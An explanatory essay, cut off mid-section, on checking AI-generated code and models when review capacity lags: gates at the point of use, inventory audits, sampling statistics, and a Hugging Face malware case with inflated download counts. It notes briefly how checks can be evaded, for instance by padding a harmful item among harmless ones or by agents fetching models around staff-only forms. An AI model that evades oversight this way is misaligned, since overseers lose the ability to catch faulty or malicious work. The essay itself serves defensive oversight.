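# Checking AI-generated work at the point of use or auditing the whole inventory

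## Why review falls behind, and the three ways to respond

Oversight of AI-generated work means checking the code, models, datasets and actions that AI systems produce, so that people don't end up depending on something faulty or harmful. Software teams have long done this kind of checking through code review, in which a colleague reads and approves each programmer's proposed change before it joins the product. Code review works only while reviewers keep pace with writers. AI coding tools speed up writing much more than reading, and a similar imbalance arises at model hubs, the public sites where people share trained model files. An overseer who cannot examine everything has to decide what to examine and when.

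Meta shows the problem at scale. A programmer there submits a diff, which is a proposed change to the shared code (other companies call it a pull request). Reviewers comment, the programmer revises the diff, and it "lands" in the codebase once accepted. An internal tool named RACER also writes diffs, following instructions for chores such as deleting dead code. It lands about 3,000 a week, 59% of them without human revisions. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that in one year the significant lines of code per human-landed diff rose by 105.9% and the number of diffs per developer by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the growth in diffs to agentic AI (tools that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). If both figures hold for the same diffs, the code per developer roughly tripled. Meanwhile, the share of diffs that reviewers dealt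 with within 24 hours fell, and in some large groups thousands of diffs sat waiting.

An artifact here means anything an AI system or its users produce that others may later rely on, such as a diff, a model file or a dataset. The inventory is all the artifacts in a repository, hub or organisation, whether or not they are used, so Meta's inventory would include both queued diffs and landed code. The point of use is the moment an artifact starts to have effects, such as when someone merges or deploys code, loads a model, feeds a dataset into training, or lets an AI agent's action go ahead. A gate is a check that an artifact must pass before that moment. Required approval before a diff lands is a gate. It is also a just-in-time check, because it happens when the diff is about to take effect rather than when its author wrote it.

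Review capacity is the number of artifacts that reviewers can examine properly in a given time. Reviewers can approve more diffs by reading each one less thoroughly, but that doesn't increase capacity. When diffs arrive faster than capacity allows, either the queue grows by the difference every week or reviewers read less thoroughly.

### Evidence from other companies

Meta is unusually large, but smaller firms show the same strain. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. It compares the change at each firm around its adoption of AI tools with the change over the same period at firms that adopted later or not at all. In the August 2026 version, which covers 718 firms, adopting coding agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Finished work, measured by the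 tasks that teams closed once the code was in production, did not increase significantly, and the estimates rule out a gain larger than 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes went back for revision.

They updated the paper in November with a sample of 655 firms and 720,542 engineers. The software writer Chris Woodruff summarised the new results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). Lines of code rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%, while finished tasks rose by 13.7%, an increase that is only borderline significant. The time from submission to approval grew by 56.1%. The queue lengthened even though these firms tried to add reviewers. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. One reason for the longer queue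 may be that 82.8% of reviews came from people who already knew the code, and a firm cannot hire such people at short notice.

Developers don't want to fill the gap themselves either. In *What are code reviews even for?* (2026), Brian Houck of the developer-research company DX cites earlier findings that developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review. In DX's own data, the median pull request had grown by 64%, so pull requests also take longer to read.

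*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, from writing code to releasing it. Successive generations of AI tools raised their coding activity by a cumulative 180%, but the number of projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. This pattern is consistent with a human bottleneck between writing and release, but it doesn't show that the bottleneck is review, because people also have to decide what to build and when to release it.

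Engineers' reports about their own teams point the same way. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. According to Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents...*, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery, and 38% said that reviews had slowed since their teams took up AI, while 25% said they had sped up. The first figure suits CodeRabbit's business, but the sponsor's interest less easily explains the answers about understanding. Although 82% said that developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand, 58% said they grasp the intent of such code but not every detail.

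### The company that doubled its output

The best evidence that thinner review may do little visible harm comes from a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of pull requests they each merged within a year, and the company paid for AI coding tools without usage limits. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By the main estimate, each developer's own adoption and use of AI accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and the rest of the rise reached all developers at once.

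Total volume grew 3.1 times while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company responded by handing more of the review to machines. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviews also became shallower, as the share of pull requests with a written review comment from a person fell from roughly 39% to 21%. Chen and Stratton's firms mostly kept reading and let the queue grow, whereas this company read less. It still had some delay, since pull requests with its AI label took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge.

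Yet the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier pull request, declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the days after one of their AI-written changes merged.

A revert happens only when somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is better than repairing it. Reverts therefore reflect faults that break something visibly and soon. If human readers had been catching many such faults and the automated reviewers were missing them, reverts should have jumped. Reverts did not jump, and He and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

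The count misses other kinds of damage. A security hole that nobody has exploited yet produces no revert, and neither does a fault that the next pull request repairs. Needless complexity may show up only years later, as slower work. The count can also include changes that did no damage. Adams and colleagues point out about their own figures that engineers sometimes revert a change merely as a precaution, and that when several changes land close together, an incident can be blamed on the wrong one.

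The share of reverts is also a weak measure because fast growth in volume lowers it by itself. Each revert undoes an earlier change, made when the company was merging fewer pull requests. Reverts per developer rose by an estimated factor of 1.4, while all pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8. Customers are affected by the number of bad changes, whatever their share of the total.

Houck stresses that review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, and defect counts do not measure the loss of that benefit. Many organisations would miss even a decline they could measure. Only 22% of the LeadDev respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production, and 24% said theirs track no review metrics at all. A flat revert rate is therefore weak evidence that an organisation checks enough. To learn more, it has to look at the artifacts directly, and since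 its capacity is limited, it can choose which ones in three ways.

### Three responses to limited capacity

Suppose that an organisation's AI tools produce 10,000 diffs a month and that its reviewers can examine 500 of them properly.

The reviewers could draw their 500 diffs at random. This is sampling, the inspection of a randomly chosen part of a collection to learn about the whole. If 15 of the 500 are bad, the estimated prevalence (the share of items that are bad) is 3%, or about 300 of the month's 10,000 diffs. A manager can use that estimate to judge whether a coding tool is good enough to keep, or whether quality has slipped since the spring. But the reviewers have found only 15 of the bad diffs, and the other 285 or so remain in the inventory, unidentified.

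In triage, reviewers still read 500 diffs, but they read the ones that seem most likely to cause trouble. The organisation ranks all the diffs by estimated risk, and reviewers start at the top. A diff might rank high because it touches payment code or comes from a tool with a poor record. With a good ranking, reviewers will find many more than 15 bad diffs. However, because they picked those diffs for looking dangerous, they can no longer estimate the prevalence of bad diffs from what they find, and nobody reads a harmful diff with a low score. Ranking well is also hard for people to do unaided. Among the LeadDev respondents, 68% said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny.

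A gate has a narrower purpose. It is used to decide whether a single item may be used now. It can prevent harm that a sample taken after the fact can only reveal. Its quality depends on its detection rate (the share of bad items it catches) and its false alarm rate (the share of good items it wrongly flags). A gate also requires no work on items that nobody tries to use. For code this makes little difference, since most proposed changes do get used; at the company that He and colleagues studied, the merge rate was still 85% at the end of the period. However, the checks have to happen when users want the items. If 8,500 of the 10,000 diffs come up for merging and people can read only 500, requiring a person to read every one will block most of the merges, unless reviewers start to approve without reading.

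Real systems can combine the three responses. Meta combined triage with a gate to deal with its own backlog, using an automated system that scores diffs by risk and lands some of the safer ones without human review. In the example above, a program could check every diff before it merges, and a risk score could pick 400 for people to read. People could spend the remaining 100 reviews on a random sample of the diffs the program passed, to find out what it misses.

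This division of labour makes sense because an automated check can run on every diff using computing time, while human reading is scarce and, for code, depends on familiarity that takes months to build. But automated checks also take up human reading, because someone usually has to look at what they flag. In the LeadDev survey, 74% of respondents said that a person always or usually verifies the findings of AI review tools. At a prevalence of 3%, 9,700 of the 10,000 diffs are good. A check with a false alarm rate of 5% would wrongly flag 485 of these, and looking into them would use up nearly all of the month's 500 human readings.

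Running time is therefore a poor measure of the burden of a check. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (Qian and Ge, 2026) divides that burden into three parts: the effort of putting an artifact into a checkable form, the resources for the check itself, and the work of establishing how far to trust the result. In its invented example, an AI agent reports a test score of 58.1 against a baseline of 52.3, but the two scores come from different versions of the test data, so the comparison is invalid. Rerunning the experiment takes about 40 minutes on a graphics processor and reproduces the 58.1 without revealing the fault. Comparing the two configuration files takes about three seconds and reveals it, provided that someone has recorded which data each score came from.

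When organisations replace human review with automated review, the work they most easily overlook is checking whether the automated review can be trusted. If a program passes 9,500 diffs a month, its owner can't tell from that figure how many of them were bad. To estimate that, people have to read some of the diffs it passed, and those count towards the same 500 readings.

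## Choosing the point of use and counting what is used

A gate saves reviewers' time only if some artifacts never reach it, and it prevents harm only if no artifact can take effect without passing it. Its designer therefore has to decide at what stage of an artifact's life to place it and estimate how many artifacts will reach that stage.

Most artifacts go through the same steps. A person or an AI system creates the artifact and uploads it where others can find it. Someone else downloads it, then loads it (if it is a model) or merges it (if it is code). A team deploys it in a product, and it then affects the world, for instance when a bank turns down a loan because of a model's output. Some artifacts skip most of these steps. For example, a command from an AI agent can take effect within a second of being created.

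### Three questions for each moment

An overseer can ask three questions about each moment on that list. Can someone still stop the use easily? Does the overseer control the step? Is the artifact in its final form, so that people will use exactly what passed the check? The answers below are for a firm that builds products on models from a public hub.

| Moment | Can the firm still stop the use cheaply? | Does the firm control the step? | Is the model in its final form? |
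|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Yes | No, the developer does | No |
| Upload | Yes | No, the hub does | No, the uploader can still replace the files |
| Download | Yes | Yes, if all downloads go through the firm's own server | Only if staff will run the model unaltered |
| Loading | Yes, but this is the last chance | Yes, on the firm's own machines | Usually |
| Deployment | At some cost, because other work now depends on the model | Yes | Yes |
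| Effect | No | Only partly | Yes |

Once an artifact has run, stopping its use soon takes much more work. In May 2026, a repository on the model hub Hugging Face was disguised as a privacy filter that OpenAI had released, but it contained software that steals passwords. HiddenLayer (2026), the security company that found it, advised in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* that anyone who had run the files on a Windows computer should wipe the machine rather than try to clean it, and replace every password stored there. Anyone who had only downloaded the files could delete them.

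The same case shows the risk of looking for the point of use in only one place. For that repository, the point of use was running a script, which the attackers told users to do straight after the download. For anyone who followed those instructions, a check when the model was loaded would have come after the script had done its damage.

A hub can refuse an upload or block a download, but it can't control what happens on a customer's computer afterwards. A firm can control what runs on its own computers, but not what the hub accepts or offers. The firm also has to account for AI agents, which now search hubs, fetch models and start jobs themselves, as the analyst firm theCUBE Research describes in *State of Open Models in 2026*. If the firm's only check is a form that staff fill in before they download a model, an agent that fetches one halfway through a job will bypass it. A server that every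 download has to go through would catch downloads by both staff and agents.

It is easy to misjudge a model's final form, because people often run a converted copy instead of the original. Hugging Face counted 28,531 conversions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, into GGUF, a file format that suits ordinary computers. The Qwen team itself published only 54 of them, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the hub's own report. A firm that checks Alibaba's original but loads someone else's conversion has not checked the file it uses. Many conversions also compress the model, and theCUBE Research advises firms to test compressed versions separately, because their behaviour and security can differ from the original's.

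A later gate is more likely to check the artifact in its final form, but an earlier one makes it easier to stop. The overseer can rule out the steps they don't control, then place the gate at the earliest remaining step after which the artifact will not change. For the firm in the table, that step is usually loading, but it can be the download if the firm stores its own copy and lets nobody alter it.

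Sometimes an artifact isn't final until stopping it has become expensive, as when a team tunes a model until the week of a product launch. The firm's staff can then check the model's licence and origin at download, since tuning won't change either, and test its behaviour after tuning ends.

For code, merging is a good point of use judged by all three questions, because the change isn't in the product yet, the company controls the shared codebase, and the programmer has finished revising.

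### What checking at first use costs

Suppose an inventory holds N artifacts, one check takes c hours, and people will eventually use a fraction u of the artifacts. A full audit takes Nc hours. Checking each artifact once, when somebody first wants to use it, takes uNc hours. This saves (1 − u)Nc hours, the time needed to check the artifacts nobody uses. If people use 5% of 10,000 artifacts and each check takes an hour, the full audit takes 10,000 hours and checking at first use takes 500.

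The first user also loses work while waiting for the check. If d is that loss for each artifact used, the total for checking at first use is uN(c + d), which is less than Nc only while u is below c/(c + d). If the check takes an hour and the wait loses the equivalent of another half hour of work, the limit on u is two thirds.

Code can easily exceed that limit. At the 85% merge rate that He and colleagues found, checking at the merge would save only 15% of the work of checking every pull request, even if waiting did no harm. This comparison also favors the audit, because it assumes that reviewers finish before anyone wants the artifact. People usually want new code merged within days, so an audit would either also delay the merge or finish after it.

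Frequent new versions also eat into the saving. Suppose that each artifact in use goes through v versions, that people use all of them, and that the unused artifacts stay as they were. Every new version needs a check, because a small alteration can introduce a fault. Checking at first use now costs uvNc. An audit that keeps up with every version costs that much plus (1 − u)Nc for the unused artifacts. The saving in hours is the same as before, but it shrinks in proportion to the total. In the example with 10,000 artifacts:

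| Versions of each used artifact | Checks at first use (hours) | Audit of every version (hours) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 10,000 | 95% |
| 20 | 10,000 | 19,500 | 49% |
| 100 | 50,000 | 59,500 | 16% |

A manager who budgets for a gate by counting artifacts but not their versions will badly underestimate the work. With 20 versions, the gate takes as many hours as one audit of the whole original inventory.

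The total rises further when the answer depends on the purpose, because every use then needs its own check. A model that is good enough to sort customer emails may not be good enough to screen job applicants, so approving it for the first use is little evidence that it suits the second. If people put each used artifact to k different uses, the total is kuNc. With u at 5%, it reaches Nc at 20 uses per artifact.

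A full audit would not remove the need for those checks, since it couldn't determine whether a model suits a purpose that nobody has thought of yet. But the overseer can separate the parts of the check. Whether a file contains malicious code doesn't depend on the purpose, so the overseer needs to check for it only once unless the file changes. The overseer then has to reassess only suitability for each new use.

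An AI agent's actions are an extreme case. The agent would carry out nearly every action it proposes, so u is close to 1, and it would carry out each one only once. A gate on these actions saves almost no work compared with checking everything. Its purpose is to stop harmful actions.

### How concentrated use is on Hugging Face

Model hubs are at the other extreme. On Hugging Face, the main one, each model sits in a repository, a folder with the model's files and a description. *State of Open Models: Summer 2026 Observations*, which the company published in August, reports that public model repositories had grown from 2.43 million to 2.96 million since the start of the year. According to The AI Wire, 85.6% of them had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5%, or about 44,400, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

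The share of little-used models is less certain than it looks. In March, Hugging Face (2026) stated that about half of its models had fewer than 200 downloads. It hosted more than two million models then, so about a million must have had 200 or more. In the summer figures, only 14.4% of 2.96 million models did, or about 426,000. A model's lifetime download count can't go down, so unless people deleted more than half a million of the better-used models in five months, the two reports must have counted downloads differently.

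The concentration of downloads among the top models is better supported, because separate counts agree on it. In the March report, the 200 most-downloaded models had 49.6% of all downloads. *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, a newsletter by the commentator Dave Friedman, covers the 3,000 most-downloaded models on 9 July 2026. According to Friedman, the top 100 had 53.4% of that group's downloads and the top 500 had 79.1%.

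The most downloaded models are mostly small and old. One of them, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a computer can search them by meaning. People and programs downloaded it about 1.55 billion times in seven months of 2026. No model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, and 13 of the 25 dated from 2022. This helps an overseer because one careful review of an old model that no longer changes can stay useful for years.

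An overseer who ranked models by likes, the site's other popularity count, would pick almost entirely different models. Only one repository was in the top 25 for both likes and downloads. People tend to like a famous new model in the weeks after its release, whereas downloads come from software that was built around a model long ago and keeps fetching it.

The inventory keeps growing, partly without human effort. Hugging Face gained about two million repositories, including datasets and applications, in the first ten months of 2026. *Hugging Face报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), reports that software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven of the new repositories in September. If agents commonly create repositories that nobody wants, a full audit will take more work every month while the number of models in use hardly changes.

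### An hour each, or twelve seconds each

Suppose a competent person can review a model in one hour, which is optimistic. At 2,000 working hours a year, reviewing all 2.96 million models would take about 1,480 person-years. Reviewing the most-downloaded 1.5% would take about 22.

Even an organisation that cleared the backlog would have to keep up with new models. The summer figures imply about 76,000 more each month. At an hour each, reviewing them would occupy some 450 full-time reviewers.

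The totals are very different for a machine check. One published check, which monitors what a model does while it runs, takes 12.3 seconds per model. At that speed, checking all 2.96 million models would take about 421 machine-days, so a hundred computers could finish in under five days. Checking the new models added each month would take about 11 machine-days, or a third of one computer's time.

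The argument for waiting until somebody wants the model is therefore strong for human review but weak for scans that take little compute. A hub that scans only the models people request saves a few hundred machine-days at most, but it makes the first user wait and loses the chance to remove a bad file before anyone has downloaded it.

False alarms would still take up human time, as they do with code. If a scan wrongly flagged 1% of the good models, and nearly all the models were good, the hub would have almost 30,000 false alarms. Investigating them at an hour each would take about 15 person-years. The hub can put off most of that work by scanning every model at upload, blocking any that are flagged, and having a person investigate only when someone asks for a blocked model. If nobody asks for most of the flagged models, most of the alarms will never need a human to investigate them.

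Repeated scans also add up. Running the 12.3-second check at every one of the 1.55 billion downloads of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a single small model, would keep more than a thousand computers busy for the full seven months. Even a quick check has to leave a record so that the next user can rely on the result.

The 22 person-years would cover a review of the most popular 1.5% of models, not of every model at its first use. A model with three downloads has already had a first user. The 85.6% figure includes models with 150 downloads as well as models with none, so u can't be calculated from it. If 90% of the models on the hub had at least one download, human review at first download would take about 1,330 person-years. That is nearly as much as the full audit, and Hugging Face could not staff either one.

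A firm that uses the hub, by contrast, can have a person review each model at first use, because it needs to review only the models that its own people and programs try to load. If it adopts 60 new models in a year, the reviews take 60 hours, however many millions of others the hub holds.

The drawback is duplication. If a thousand firms each spend an hour checking the same popular model, they spend a thousand hours on a check the hub could have done in one. A shared review therefore makes more sense for the 44,400 most popular models, provided each firm can confirm that it received the same file the reviewers examined.

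### Popularity as a substitute for use

All of these figures count downloads rather than uses. Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files (Lambert and Brand, 2026). Many software teams have automated tests that download a fresh copy of a model every time they run, so a single team can produce thousands of downloads without a customer ever seeing the model's output. Hugging Face acknowledges that such automated systems inflate download counts, particularly for small models.

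Download counts can also understate use. If a company downloads a model once, copies it to a thousand of its own servers and uses it to answer millions of customers, the hub would record one download. The AI Wire repeats the summer report's warning that activity on the hub doesn't measure private deployments or the use of models through another company's online service.

A comparison with earlier data shows how much the counting method matters. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) used weekly download histories to count 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025, and estimates that these models account for 97.6% of all downloads. Yet the summer figures give a single model 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Demand has certainly grown, but a difference that large suggests that the two datasets don't count the same thing, perhaps because they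 treat automated requests differently. The paper describes downloads as a proxy, not a measure of deployment.

An overseer can reasonably use download counts to tell a model with a billion downloads from one with fifty, but not to estimate how many people depend on either. A firm doesn't need the hub's counts for its own planning, because it can log which models its machines load and how often, and calculate its own u from that.

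Someone can also inflate the counts on purpose. The fake privacy filter had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and was first on Hugging Face's list of trending repositories. HiddenLayer considered these numbers almost certainly inflated to make the repository look legitimate. It had direct evidence about the likes, because 657 of the 667 accounts had names that followed one of two patterns, either a first and last name with three digits or an adjective and a noun with four. Its conclusion about the downloads is an inference, though a plausible one, because a simple program can request a file any number of times. It is still unknown how many of the 244,000 downloads were by real people putting themselves at risk.

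The effect on oversight depends on how reviewers use the count. If they review the most-downloaded models first, an attacker who inflates a malicious model's count gets it reviewed sooner, but only if the reviewers update their queue often. A list drawn up once a month would probably have missed a repository that rose to the top in less than a day.

Inflation does the most damage where people treat popularity as a sign of quality. A firm might let its staff load any model with more than 100,000 downloads without review, assuming that somebody would have noticed a problem by then. The fake filter would have met that condition on its first day. The opposite rule, reviewing only models above a certain number of downloads, will miss an attacker who spreads the same code over many obscure repositories. HiddenLayer found nearly the same malicious code in six other repositories under a different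 account, all uploaded about two weeks earlier.

Rarely used models can do harm even when no one manipulates the counts. A policy of reviewing the top 1.5% of models would cover 99.2% of downloads. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and the Qwen models alone had about 3.5 billion downloads in seven months, so the remaining 0.8% accounts for at least 28 million downloads of unreviewed models.

Those downloads may well be riskier than average. A malicious model starts with no downloads, like any new upload, and hubs and security companies try to get it removed before it collects many. The most downloaded models have mostly been in use for years, so people have had many chances to discover faults in them. A rule that triggers a review at 200 downloads also leaves the first 199 unreviewed. If the model steals passwords, the review comes too late for everyone who ran it before then.

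Checking at first use closes this gap because the check applies regardless of a model's download count. An attacker also gains nothing at the check by inflating that count. This is the better rule for a firm with a manageable number of models. The nearest equivalent for a hub is to scan every model automatically at upload and have people review the most popular models, along with any flagged model that someone requests.

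If a firm sets up such a gate today, it won't check the many models that the firm started using long ago. Reviewers can use popularity to order that backlog, starting with the models the firm's own systems load most often, while every new model waits for its check.

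## Sampling the inventory and reading the result

Checking models at first use gives a company knowledge only of the models it loads. Some organizations need to know about the whole inventory. For example, a hub has to judge how much malicious code it hosts, and a company may want to know how many faults its AI tools have already put into its product. They can estimate this from a random sample at a small fraction of the cost of a full audit, as long as the problem is common enough to turn up in the sample.

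### Acceptance sampling

Factories faced the same shortage of inspectors a century ago. Companies that bought parts by the thousand could not test every one, and some tests destroyed the part. Dodge and Romig, who worked in the Bell telephone system, developed a method called acceptance sampling. Their paper *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929) used probability theory to show how a buyer can judge a lot (a batch that a producer submits as a unit) from a sample, at the lowest inspection cost. They later published the tables that Bell's inspectors used in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941). NIST, the United States standards agency, lists destructive tests, high cost and lack of time among the reasons to sample. The last two apply to AI-generated work.

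In the simplest plan, an inspector draws b items at random from a lot of n and accepts the lot if none of them is bad. Other plans tolerate a set number of bad items in the sample. The American Society for Quality (ASQ) credits Dodge and his colleagues with naming the two ways a plan can go wrong. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a lot that is too bad, and the producer's risk is the chance of rejecting one that is good enough. A strict plan can have a high producer's risk. For example, if a manager considers 0.5% bad diffs acceptable, an inspector who reads 500 of a month's 10,000 diffs and tolerates no bad ones will still reject a month with that rate about 92% of the time.

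In some of the early Bell plans, inspectors went through every item in a rejected lot and removed the bad ones. For an AI tool whose diffs arrive in batches of 1,000, reviewers could read 50 from each batch and, if any were bad, read the whole batch and remove the bad diffs. If they recognise every bad diff they read, the average prevalence of bad diffs across all batches after review stays below about 0.7% however poor the tool is, because a poor batch rarely passes without a full read.

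At a prevalence of 3%, nearly four batches in five would fail, and the reviewers would read about 800 of every 1,000 diffs. At a prevalence of 0.1%, they would read just under 100. The plan therefore saves much work only when the tool is already good. Reviewers who can read just one diff in 20 would have to send rejected batches back to the team that produced them.

The lot also has to come from a single process. If a company updates its coding tool mid-month, a sample of the earlier diffs is weak evidence about the later ones, so the company should treat the two groups as separate lots.

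### What a clean sample rules out

The probability that a sample misses every bad item follows from counting. A reviewer can choose b items out of n in C(n, b) ways (read "n choose b"), and a random draw makes all of these choices equally likely. If f of the items are bad, C(n − f, b) of the choices contain only good items. The chance of missing all f bad items is therefore

C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

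A lot of 50 items contains 5 bad ones, and an inspector draws a random sample of 5. The first item drawn is good with probability 45/50, the second with probability 44/49 if the first was good, and so on down to 41/46 for the fifth. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.58 that the sample contains no bad items, so the lot will pass this inspection more often than not, even though one item in ten is bad.

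When few items are bad, a simpler formula gives about the same result. Each bad item has a b/n chance of being sampled, so the chance that the sample misses all f of them is about (1 − b/n)^f. For reviewers who read 500 of 10,000 diffs, this is 0.95^f. They would miss a single bad diff 95% of the time and all of ten bad diffs 60% of the time. The chance of missing every bad diff falls below 5% only when there are at least 59 of them.

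If the reviewers find nothing wrong in 500 diffs, they can rule out with 95% confidence that 59 or more of the month's 10,000 were bad, a prevalence of about 0.6%. In general, if all b items in a sample are good, the 95% upper bound on prevalence is about 3/b, provided that the sample is a small part of the inventory. The 3 comes from the chance of drawing b good items when the prevalence is x, which is (1 − x)^b, or roughly e^(−xb). That chance falls to 5% when xb equals ln 20, or about 3. One bad item in the sample raises the bound to about 4.7/b, and two raise it to about 6.3/b.

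The 95% describes how often the method works. If the true prevalence were above the bound, fewer than one sample in 20 would come out clean. A manager can't read this as a 95% probability that the prevalence in this month's diffs is below the bound, because that probability also depends on how good the tool was likely to be before anyone checked the sample.

### Rare harms and common faults

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious ones. If those five were the only ones, a random sample of 10,000 repositories would have had about a 1.5% chance of including at least one of them.

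For a 95% chance of catching at least one of the five, reviewers would have to sample about 45% of the inventory, or 1.48 million repositories. At an hour each, that would take about 740 person-years, and they would still miss more than half of the five on average. For a 95% chance of catching all five, they would have to check 99% of the inventory. A few poisoned documents in a huge training dataset are just as hard to find by sampling.

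The reviewers would most likely find no malicious repositories in a sample of 10,000, and that result is also easy to misread. The upper bound on the malicious share would be 0.03%, or about 980 repositories on this hub, so the reviewers could not tell whether the hub had none, five or several hundred.

Sampling works much better when a fault is common. Suppose reviewers want to know what share of a hub's models lack a usable licence, and they find 80 without one in a random sample of 400. The estimate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 16% to 24%. That is precise enough to decide whether to launch a campaign about licences. The interval would be about as wide for a hub of 10,000 models as for one of three million, because its width depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the inventory size. To halve the width, the reviewers would have to check four times as many models.

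A change in the prevalence of bad diffs is harder to measure than the prevalence itself. If it rose from 3% one month to 4% the next, reviewers who sampled 500 diffs each month would usually be unable to distinguish the rise from chance. They would need to sample about 5,300 diffs each month to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A manager who relies on small monthly samples will notice a sharp drop in quality but may miss a slow decline for a long time.

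Sampling can be easier when an AI tool makes the same mistake repeatedly. If it copies the same insecure piece of code into 300 of 10,000 diffs, a sample of 500 is almost certain to include an example. The reviewers can then search the whole codebase for that pattern to find the other copies without reading everything. Sampling is unreliable for finding a fault that occurs only once and resembles no other.

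### The predictive value of a pass

People also sample within a single artifact. Someone who receives a long AI-written report may look up five of its claims, find them correct and forward the report. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) calculates how much trust such a report deserves. Its measure, the predictive value of a pass, is the probability that an artifact contains no false or unsupported claims, given that the check found none.

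In their model, a share p of all objects is reliable, meaning free of such claims. A reliable object always passes. An unreliable one has n claims, of which f are false or unsupported, and it passes a check of b claims with probability q = C(n − f, b)/C(n, b), the same formula as for a lot. The objects that pass are therefore the reliable ones, a share p of the total, and the lucky unreliable ones, a share (1 − p)q. The predictive value of a pass is the reliable share of these:

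p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose half of 1,000 reports are reliable and the other half contain two false claims each. If each report has 10 claims and a reader checks five, all 500 reliable reports pass and so do about 111 unreliable ones, so a report that passes has an 82% chance of being reliable. If each report has 80 claims and the reader still checks five, about 439 unreliable reports pass and that chance falls to 53%, barely above the 50% before any checks.

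To test the model, Bańka and Chudziak built objects from two public collections of labelled claims, FEVEROUS, whose evidence includes text and tables, and FEVER, whose evidence is text only. They counted a claim as good if the collection labelled it as supported, and as bad if the label was "refuted" or "not enough information". For each combination of settings they put together 1,000 reliable and 1,000 unreliable objects and ran 20 random checks on every one, with p set at one half. These are some of the results for FEVEROUS:

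| Claims in the object | Bad claims | Claims checked | Unreliable objects that passed | Predictive value of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 22.0% | 0.820 |
| 80 | 2 | 5 | 88.0% | 0.532 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.3% | 0.997 |
| 80 | 5 | 5 | 72.0% | 0.581 |
| 80 | 5 | 3 | 81.9% | 0.550 |
| 80 | 5 | 10 | 50.0% | 0.667 |

In the first two rows, the share of all objects that passed rose from 61% to 94% as the objects grew. A manager who watched only the pass rate would have thought quality was improving. The figures for FEVER were nearly the same, with a fall from 0.818 to 0.533.

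The decline was much smaller when the number of bad claims grew in proportion to the total. With one claim in five bad at every size, the predictive value fell from 0.819 at 10 claims to 0.761 at 80. The dangerous case is a long, mostly correct object with a few errors, which a good AI system tends to produce. An attacker can also create that case deliberately by surrounding a harmful item with harmless ones.

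In these experiments, Bańka and Chudziak used the collections' own labels as the verdict on each claim, so their simulated reader never made a mistake, and they drew the claims uniformly at random. The formula has to hold under those conditions, so the simulations confirm only that they applied it correctly. They acknowledge that in real objects some claims may matter more than others and errors may occur together, and that real checkers make mistakes. A person who knows the subject would pick the suspicious claims first and could do better than the formula.

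The model may be too favorable to long objects, though, because it keeps p at one half whatever their length. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, 82% of 10-claim reports are free of errors but only 20% of 80-claim reports are. Five successful checks per report raise those figures to 90% and 22%. Because the claims are independent, each check clears only the claim it covers, and each of the 75 unchecked claims in the long report is as likely to be false as before.

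The formula can also be solved for the number of checks needed to reach a given predictive value. With p at one half and two bad claims, a predictive value of at least 0.8 takes 5 checks for an object of 10 claims and 40 for one of 80. Reaching 0.9 takes 7 and 53 checks. The predictive value to aim for depends on the stakes. If using a reliable object brings a benefit V and using an unreliable one causes a loss L, accepting the object makes sense only when the predictive value is at least L/(V + L). If the loss is nine times the benefit, this threshold is 0.9.

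The number of checks has to grow roughly in proportion to the length of the object, or the objects have to stay short. In code review, likewise, an approval becomes less reliable as pull requests get longer if the reviewer still examines the same number of places in each one.

### Sampling by use

All the samples so far give every item the same chance of selection. An overseer who cares how often people encounter something bad should sample uses instead. Social media companies do this to estimate how much rule-breaking content people see. As Facebook (2019) explained, a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post seen once.

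The result is a use-weighted prevalence. If item j has C_j uses, and Y_j is 1 when the item is bad and 0 when it is good, the use-weighted prevalence is the sum of C_j × Y_j over all items, divided by the sum of C_j. It can be very different from the share of items that are bad, as two invented firms show:

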